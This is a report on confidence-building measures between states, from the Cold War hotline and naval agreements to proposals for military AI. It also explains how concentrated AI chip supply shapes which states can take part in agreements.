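# Confidence-building measures between states on AI, and how the concentration of chip supply shapes who can join agreements

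## What confidence-building measures are and how AI chips are made

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a state's conduct more predictable to other states without limiting its forces or capabilities. For example, two rivals may set up a direct line between their capitals or warn each other before a large military exercise. Both keep all their weapons, but they are less likely to mistake an accident or a drill for an attack. Diplomats developed such measures during the Cold War, from 1963 onwards, including hotlines, rules for conduct at sea and advance notice of exercises. Some governments and researchers now want similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI).

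The most capable AI systems run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running AI models. Companies install them in data centres by the thousand. A few firms in a few states make these chips and the machines that produce them, so any AI agreement that covers hardware also affects those firms and the governments with legal power over them.

### Predictability without limits

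The United Nations defines confidence-building measures as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tensions" and to build trust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from that definition. The measures are voluntary, and a state can adopt one alone, with a single rival or in a large group. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975 at the Helsinki Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had 35 participating states.

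The simplest confidence-building measure is communication, such as a hotline that lets a leader ask what has happened before deciding how to respond. In an information exchange, two defence ministries might swap yearly descriptions of their forces. Notification concerns a single event, as when a state announces a missile test days ahead so that nobody mistakes the launch for an attack. A government practises observation when it invites foreign officers to watch its military exercise. Voluntary restraint goes a little further because the state gives up some conduct, such as flying combat aircraft close to a neighbour's border, though it keeps the aircraft and can withdraw the promise.

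An arms control agreement, by contrast, limits what states may build, hold or use. If two governments agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, that would be arms control, and each would want verification, meaning a way to check that the other was complying. An agreement only to tell each other promptly when an AI system had caused a serious accident would be a confidence-building measure. It would not require either government to give up anything it owns or plans to build, but neither could be sure it was hearing about every accident.

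Puscas acknowledges that confidence-building measures are hard to enforce or verify because they are voluntary. States have carried them out selectively, used them to deceive, or dropped them after a change in domestic politics. Sometimes, however, states took part only because the measures were voluntary. She concludes that the measures cannot replace arms control treaties or other binding instruments but can clarify intentions and correct false impressions. They do not resolve the causes of a conflict.

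### One chip, from design to data centre

An Nvidia processor of the kind used in AI data centres starts as a design, which can take thousands of engineers years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (Jackson and Hogg, 2025). Three firms, Cadence and Synopsys in the United States and Arm in Britain, account for more than 60% of the market for the specialised design software the engineers need and 70% of the market for the ready-made circuit blocks that go into a design.

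Nvidia, an American firm, has over 80% of the market for graphics processing units used in AI, the most common type of AI chip. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, covers all AI compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. By that measure, Nvidia's share is over 60%, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, five companies design the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI capacity: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, which is also American, and China's Huawei.

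Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with a lithography machine, which projects patterns of light. The latest generations of chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only firm that sells EUV machines. Its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon make other lithography equipment but have not made EUV work commercially. ASML has critical suppliers of its own, including the German optics company Carl Zeiss, which makes parts for the machines through a subsidiary in which ASML holds 24.9%.

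The foundry is almost certainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Using 2024 data, Jackson and Hogg estimate that TSMC does over 60% of all contract chipmaking and 90% for the most advanced chips. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (AI chips) used its technology. The company's own claim deserves some caution, but Stanford HAI's 2026 report also found that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's Samsung is second in foundry revenue. Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment.

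AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. SK Hynix of South Korea had over 50% of this market in 2025. Its main rivals are Samsung and the American firm Micron, and all three both design and manufacture their memory.

In the next step, packaging, a plant joins processor and memory into one unit, encloses it and tests it. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States, and JCET and Tongfu in China package ordinary chips, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package AI chips themselves. Jackson and Hogg found little public information on market shares at this stage. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

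The finished chip is installed in a server rack in a data centre, which houses thousands of chips and supplies their power and cooling. Its owner will probably be one of five American "hyperscalers", the industry's word for companies that run computing on this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Many AI developers rent from them, so a laboratory can train a leading model without owning the chips.

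A chokepoint is a stage in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can halt it, and a supplier state is a state with legal authority over a firm at a chokepoint. EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint, which makes the Netherlands a supplier state even though it designs no leading AI chip. Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has most memory production, and the United States has Nvidia and much of the design software. Data centres fit the definition of a chokepoint less well because, although five owners hold most of the compute, a customer turned away by one can try another. Supplier states usually exercise their authority through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad, and they have already formed coalitions to use these controls.

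### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

An AI system needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Policy papers concentrate on chips largely because of an argument that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail. Outsiders can detect compute, its holder can withhold it, anyone with access can count it, and few firms supply it. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and gives no other input such a rating. Some developments since its publication in early 2024 have strengthened the argument, and others have weakened it.

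Detection has become easier in one respect, because the sites have grown. Sastry and colleagues wrote of AI supercomputers that drew dozens of megawatts. By March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and required 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A site that size is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, few enough for inspectors to work through. But those sites account for only about 27% of deployed AI compute, and the rest is in smaller ones. An operator might also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. And a satellite picture of a building does not show which models run inside it, or whether the machines are doing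 AI work at all, so finding that out requires the owner's cooperation.

Withholding chips works because they are physical objects. Whoever has a chip can unplug it or cut off a user's connection, and while one customer is using its capacity, nobody else can. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the copies survive if the original disappears. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

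Chips can still be smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, includes an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, measured in peak operations per second. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. So a supplier state can make chips scarcer and more expensive for a buyer it wants to exclude, but it has not managed to keep them out entirely.

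Chips are easier to measure than AI talent because they come in whole units with published specifications for operations per second, memory, and the speed of the links between them. US export rules reduce much of this to one number, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A government could give an exact figure for its compute by opening its data centres, but rivals have to estimate it from outside. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports two estimates that different writers made independently, one by adding up supplies and the other from what Chinese models need. Both came out near 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the article claims confidence only within an order of magnitude, chiefly because of smuggling and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

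Concentration of supply, the last of the four, supports the others. With one maker of EUV machines and one dominant foundry, there are few places to watch and few firms to instruct. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues add that this could change, and mention analysts who think high-end chips can be made without EUV, though much less efficiently. They also warn that controls give excluded states a reason to build their own supply chain, and that better algorithms or small specialised models may one day make dangerous capabilities possible with little compute. An agreement based on counting chips would not detect such capabilities.

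### Who has the compute

In the newest estimate by country, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. About 18% has gone to all other countries. Almost every advanced chip is packaged in Taiwan, so customs records give a good idea of where the chips go next, and production data cover China's domestic output. For the first half of 2026 alone, the estimated American share is 78%. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of them are weaker models.

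Policy papers still cite an older split of AI supercomputer performance, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives these shares for around May 2025, based on a dataset of 500 large AI computers. The 15% figure measures the performance of known machines, while the 10% figure is based on chip shipments, so the difference does not by itself show a Chinese decline.

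China's share of AI compute also depends on whether it is measured by location, ownership or use. Its share by ownership is smaller than its share by location. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its share by use is larger than its share by location, because Chinese firms rent capacity in other countries, which a count by location credits to the host country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals made up about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models.

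Most other states have very little. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the older Epoch figures and puts the whole European Union at 5%. Its chart for October 2025 shows the G7 countries other than the United States with a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,079,000 for the United States. Those totals are far below the world's actual stock, so only the ratio between them, roughly one to fourteen, is useful. A dependent state is one that must get its AI chips, or access to them, from others, and on this evidence nearly every state is dependent to some degree. China is hard to classify because it depends on others for its best chips but also produces its own.

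The concentration of chip supply can affect who joins an agreement on AI in three ways. An agreement may need the consent of a supplier state, because a limit on compute does little if the state that controls chip supply stays outside. Governments that control a chokepoint may exclude a buyer from the chips or from the agreement. A state without chips may have little to offer in a negotiation and few data centres for the others to verify.

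## Hotlines, rules at sea and notified exercises since 1963

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. A second, tougher Soviet message reached the White House before American officials had answered the first. EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the hotline to these difficulties. The two governments agreed to set it up on 20 June 1963.

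The US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) requires only that each government look after the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Neither government has to reply. The link, popularly known as the "red phone", was a teletype, which carried typed text. American officials wanted to reserve it for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

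The hotline's value in a crisis is clearest in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Otherwise, Soviet commanders who saw them take off might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

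Nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the message, so even this case does not prove that the hotline prevented a clash. But both governments thought the hotline worth improving. They modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to a commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding*. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines so that leaders could send each other maps and charts.

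### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies met far more often than their leaders spoke. As the Soviet fleet grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft began to follow American ones around the world, and crews on both sides bumped each other's ships, flew low over their decks and rehearsed attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts how a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Soviet warships also collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan.

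The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. McKinney (2019), reviewing naval historian David Winkler's standard history, *Incidents at Sea*, writes that Soviet officials apparently feared their young, inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. Naval staff negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two sides signed it on 25 May 1972, at President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

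The agreement regulates how crews behave near each other on the high seas. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. A ship watching another must not endanger it or get in its way, and everyone must keep clear of a carrier launching aircraft. Commanders may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at another ship's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also gives advance warning of dangerous activity at sea. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to cover simulated attacks on non-military ships. The agreement does not limit how many ships either side may build or where on the high seas it may send them.

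The agreement sets no fixed minimum distances. The Soviet Union wanted them, but the US Navy refused and still opposed them 45 years later, according to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement also has no rules for submarines operating against other submarines, again at American insistence.

Complaints go through naval attachés, without involving the foreign ministries, and the navies hold an annual review. Winkler considers these two arrangements essential to the agreement's survival. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

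The agreement is most often credited with reducing incidents from a hundred a year to forty within two years. Pedrozo takes these figures from a 2009 article and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, says only that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, an early test of the agreement, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

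I would not be surprised

 if the general thaw in relations after 1972 explains part of the fall. McKinney adds that Winkler interviewed nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources, so the Soviet view of who caused the incidents is missing. Lehman's account is better evidence of cause and effect than the totals, because it connects particular complaints to particular changes in behaviour.

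The agreement has also failed at times. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were exercising a right of passage close to the Crimean coast. The agreement covered only the high seas, so it was unclear how its rules applied that close to shore. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, where the rules did apply. Moss also describes a Russian fighter that came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft in November 2017, four months after the two navies held a review meeting in Rhode Island.

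### The Vienna Document

In Europe, states worried that a large exercise on land looks much like the start of an invasion. The Helsinki conference of 1975 introduced advance notice of exercises, and the Vienna Document of 1990, last revised in 2011, imposed stricter duties. It applies to the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia.

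Under the Vienna Document 2011, a state must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 troops or more, and must invite foreign observers if it involves 13,000 or more. States also exchange information about their forces and budgets each year and accept some inspections. If a neighbour asks about unusual military activity, the state has 48 hours to reply. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) explains that such measures let a state show peaceful intentions and let others notice when it departs from the agreed routine.

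Russia found ways around the Vienna Document's thresholds. The document waives the 42 days' notice for exercises that surprise the troops themselves, and Russia held large exercises of this kind. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just below the number that requires observers, while Western governments believed the true figure was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activity to ask about the Russian forces gathering near its border. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia did not answer, and Russia invaded later that month.

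The silence gave Ukraine and its allies one more reason for alarm, which is part of the document's purpose. But the document could not stop an attack that Russia had decided to make. Miotto thinks the parties are unlikely to update it soon because the war has destroyed so much trust.

### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have also had channels, with poorer results. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for eleven days. American officials recalled that their Chinese counterparts did not take their calls in the first hours. That September, the two countries discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam under their 1998 agreement on maritime consultations. Eurasia Review's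 *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes the 1998 agreement as little more than one "to talk about talking".

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers an explanation that fits this reply. China seems to regard military links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, whereas American officials think the links are most useful when relations are worst.

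Pedrozo, who advised on the 1998 agreement, argued in 2012 against copying the Soviet naval agreement with China. Some of his reasons are out of date, such as the weakness of the Chinese navy, which then had no aircraft carrier, but another still matters. An agreement between navies would not have covered the two cargo ships that made the dangerous manoeuvres when Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable in 2009. He also points out that the Soviet Union shared the American interest in free navigation, while China disputes the right of foreign military ships to gather information within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

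Agreements between China and India to limit military activity along their border have had more mixed results. Despite these agreements, their troops have fought deadly clashes there since 2020. The troops used fists and clubs, and CNAS suggests that the agreements may have kept the death toll down by discouraging firearms. Some Indian observers say both sides now regularly violate the agreements.

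### Do the measures need good relations?

These failures support the old objection that confidence-building measures work only when relations are already improving, and so add little. The naval agreement was one of nearly a dozen that the two governments signed at the 1972 summit, during détente. Miotto writes that negotiating such measures depends on trust between states. The Century Foundation's *Oceans of Opportunity* endorses the security analyst James Macintosh's view that the change in the relationship matters more than the measures themselves.

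The dates of the other agreements fit this objection less well. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline soon after coming close to nuclear war, just as governments agreed on a convention for reporting nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The United States first proposed the naval talks during the Vietnam War.

The best reply is from 1980, when the United States attended the annual review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement in Moscow a few months after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea that April. The Americans counted six violations in eight days, then two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due on 12 May, but M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon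 legal adviser, objected that a postponement might let the Soviets claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. At the review, the Americans complained about the Harlan County and declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

Annual reviews continued through the early 1980s. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and the Soviets stopped, according to the American fleet commander.

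The objection partly explains how states reach agreements, but not why this one kept working when relations collapsed. McKinney concludes from the history that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. Both navies had ships and crews to lose, and the Soviet Navy had a further reason to protect the arrangement, which gave it a standing with the Americans that the Soviet army lacked. A shared fear of accidents seems to matter more than friendliness. A hotline is much less useful when a government uses the danger to apply pressure or withholds contact as a bargaining tool.

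The United States and Russia now have no arms control agreement between them for the first time since 1972, but limited bilateral agreements to announce missile launches in advance have proved durable, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). Such records have encouraged proposals to adapt the older measures to AI. For example, the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested an agreement on autonomous systems, similar to the one on incidents at sea, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

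### Why inspection is harder to accept

Arms control is rare, even though it would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states avoid it because inspectors may learn too much. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

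Their model has two states, here called the inspector and the host. The host could arm in secret, and the inspector could respond with an attack or an arms build-up. In a deal, the host agrees not to arm and receives better terms in their dispute. For the host to comply, the expected loss from cheating must be at least as large as the expected gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in a given round, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that round. S is the value a deal saves by avoiding conflict, G is what the host gains from new arms compared with its position if punished, and k is the cost of trying. δ discounts the next round. The inequality sets a minimum for τ.

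There is also a maximum level of detection, because better detection usually requires more access, and more access improves the inspector's prospects in a conflict. Above that maximum, the inspector would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If spies and satellites alone can provide the minimum, the states can agree without inspections.

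In an invented example, the whole dispute is worth 10. A conflict now would leave the inspector with 5 and the host with 3, and would destroy the other 2, so S is 2. A newly armed host could expect 8, so G is 8 − 3 = 5. If δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.18, the gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.18 = 0.72. The loss reaches 0.72 when τ is 25%, so a one-in-four chance of detection per round would be enough if inspections revealed nothing else.

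Suppose that spying alone detects 10% of attempts, and that every further 10 percentage points shifts some value in a conflict from host to inspector. With these numbers, Coe and Vaynman's second condition requires the inspector's value in a conflict to stay at or below 6.2. The minimum rises too, because an inspector with better prospects in a conflict wants more for itself and has less to offer the host.

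| Host | Value shifted per extra 10 points of detection | Minimum detection | Maximum detection | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets at the sites | 0.2 | 30% | 70% | Yes |
| Many other secrets at the sites | 0.5 | 50% | 34% | No |

The two hosts are equally tempted to cheat. The deal with the more secretive host fails because any inspection good enough to deter cheating would also expose that host to attack.

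Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

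Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that are easy to observe. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspections would have revealed the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had.

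The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

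Trachtenberg (2025) argues instead, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, that agreements are lacking because Russia and China do not want the stability the United States seeks. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims do not rule out a deal if monitoring is good enough and safe enough, and the battleship limits among rival powers support this view. Their missile case is less clear because the Soviet leadership decided that inspections were safe while it was also improving relations with Washington, so the two causes are hard to separate.

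Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about arms limits also helps to explain why states accept confidence-building measures that reveal little. A hotline reveals only the messages a leader chooses to send. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a captain can see whether the other ship keeps clear, and neither navy has to open a base to the other. Rules for submarines would have been hard to apply without revealing their positions, which may be why the United States left submarines out. Miotto reports a similar pattern in cyber security, where rivals may exchange descriptions of their doctrines but are unlikely to let each other observe exercises. The Vienna Document provides for more access than the hotline or the naval agreement, and Russia announced troop numbers for Zapad 2017 that were just below the level at which it would have had to invite observers.

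## Measures proposed for AI since the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop

In August 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). The workshop's participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil-society groups. Some stayed anonymous, but none of the 23 named authors gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, so the proposed measures mostly reflect a Western view of what rivals might accept.

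The workshop dealt with foundation models, large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Participants focused on three dangers: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and military escalation through misperception. They left out cyber attacks, which they thought deserved a separate forum.

In 2023 there was hardly any evidence about foundation models in military crises, so the participants reasoned from older technology. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system had first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of the nearby USS Sides correctly concluded that it was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis system more than his own judgement and did not tell the Vincennes. Shoker and colleagues expect AI to make such errors more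 likely, because it speeds up targeting and its reasoning is hard to inspect.

### What the workshop proposed

A hotline for AI would let one government ask another whether a commander or a malfunctioning system had caused an attack. Governments could also use it beforehand to explain which actions they would not tolerate. A caller gives away little, but workshop participants saw a new difficulty in a world with three major military powers, since one might exploit crisis messages between the other two. Fakes are another problem. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, and participants expected fakes that could hold a conversation. The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026.

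Incident sharing means reporting accidents and near misses to a common database, as the aviation industry does. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. Workshop participants wanted a similar database for international security, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour by models. Such reports could show a rival where a system is weak. Other industries limit this risk by removing names from the data or using a trusted third party, and participants thought AI developers could do the same. They could not agree on what would count as an incident. A model that turns out to be able to design a biochemical agent is a different problem from a person who uses an ordinary model to spread disinformation.

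A system card is a document in which a developer describes what an AI system is for, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, so the measure was already in use before the workshop's results appeared. Readers learn what a system can do without getting the research details needed to copy it. For military systems, Shoker and colleagues wanted the card to cover the risk that operators trust the machine too much. A card could also help outsiders interpret an accident. When a 2021 UN report described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, experts could not agree whether it had acted autonomously.

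Outsiders struggle to check system cards. The cards often describe a model before its developer has trained it further for release, but the public can use only the released version. A military rival might exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to publish system cards for advanced military AI, since an honest card would reveal their forces' weaknesses to adversaries. States could instead publish their procedures, such as how they test a system and who must approve its use. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons sets out some of these procedures.

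Content provenance attaches a record of origin and later edits to an image, recording or text. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Sony and the BBC develops technical standards for these records. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated material that software can detect. If a foreign ministry always marked its AI-generated material, another government could trace it to its source. The ministry would reveal only that it had used AI, but some states like tools that leave no trace because they can then deny an action. Watermarks are also easy to remove from a text by rewording it, and ordinary image compression can remove some from pictures. Many public image generators already used watermarks by 2023, and AI companies had made watermarking commitments to the White House.

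In a joint red-teaming exercise, testers from several organisations try to make a model do something dangerous, which shows a rival what the model can do. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through a simulated crisis, which gives a rival some idea of how their government would respond in an emergency. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to a public test of their models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. For states, workshop participants suggested adding foundation models to Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO centre that drew over 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Rivals could start with unofficial meetings of experts, although Shoker and colleagues concede that even a simulation is hard to organise when trust is low.

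The last proposal was for laboratories to share datasets and evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or safety). A shared dataset might contain requests about chemical or biological weapons that every model should refuse, though refusals protect only against dangers already identified. Compiling such a dataset is risky if it collects dangerous knowledge in one place, so the participants favoured starting with information that is already public. American arms export rules also restrict what a company may tell foreigners about weapons, so many laboratories test their models only on information the rules do not cover. Some companies were already publishing evaluations in 2023.

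Firms had already begun most of these practices for customers and regulators at home, so they were easy to propose. For the same reason, their adoption by firms is weak evidence of confidence between states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) still describes existing AI commitments as ones in which each party checks its own compliance.

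### Proposals for armed forces

In a narrower 2021 proposal for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre called for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" covering military systems, especially in the air and at sea. According to the passage that Shoker and colleagues quote, it was meant to prevent accidental escalation and reduce "ambiguity about the extent of human intention" behind a machine's actions. The agreement would help a government decide whether it was under attack, while the workshop's incident sharing would mainly help developers learn from failures.

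In 2024, CNAS set out a detailed three-stage plan for confidence-building measures on uncrewed ships and aircraft. The United States, together with allies such as Japan and Australia, would first announce rules for its own uncrewed systems. It would then seek small amendments to its existing maritime and air safety agreements with China. The third stage would be a fuller agreement, under which both sides would provide radio frequencies so that crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones. Neither side would blind an uncrewed vessel's navigation sensors or arm such a vessel with nuclear weapons. Either could suspend the measures at any time, except the ban on nuclear weapons.

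Miotto proposes adapting the Vienna Document so that states would include military AI in the plans and budgets they exchange and demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to each other. After an accident, the state whose forces were involved would explain it through a standing point of contact. He deliberately focuses on equipment and would let states keep their software secret. He argues that if a neighbour starts flying AI-guided drones along the border, a government will care more about why they are there than about how well the software works. His proposal does not cover warships, because the relevant parts of the Vienna Document do not.

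In a second report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2024) offered ten ideas for discussion among all UN members. They range from publishing a national AI strategy to a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In May 2024 she presented them to delegates from selected states and asked them to score each idea from 1 to 4 on both political acceptability and likely impact.

| Idea | Acceptability | Impact |
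|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently, and the gaps between most of the scores are small. Still, the delegates' favourite measure was one that a state can carry out alone, without requiring anything from a rival. Talks between militaries scored well on both scales, perhaps because they commit states only to talking.

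### Two uncrewed vessels in disputed waters

The table applies each proposal to an invented case, although Miotto's applies only by analogy. In this case, two uncrewed naval vessels, one American and one Chinese, meet in waters that China claims and the United States regards as international. The Chinese vessel turns across the American vessel's path and they collide. The American vessel then stops responding to its operators and drifts towards a Chinese-held island.

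| Proposal | Before the meeting | As the vessels meet | After the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop list | Publish system cards; rehearse a collision in a table-top exercise | No specific rule | Call on the hotline; report the incident; mark any AI-generated images |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Agree on how to handle incidents with autonomous military systems | Follow any conduct rules in the agreement | Clarify whether a person intended the manoeuvre |
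| CNAS | Extend existing safety agreements to uncrewed vessels; provide radio frequencies | Keep clear under the normal rules; leave the other vessel's sensors alone | Signal that the American vessel is out of control |
| Miotto | Exchange plans and budgets; demonstrate the new vessels | No specific rule | Explain through the point of contact; discuss the incident at a regular meeting |
| UNIDIR list | Discuss such a collision in talks between the militaries | Follow a code of conduct, if states have agreed one | Use an incident-reporting mechanism |

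CNAS's proposals are most useful when ships meet, because they build on rules that sailors already use. The international collision regulations set out when a ship must give way, and the two countries refer to them in their safety agreements. They would need to amend those agreements to cover uncrewed ships. As of early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was planning voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028.

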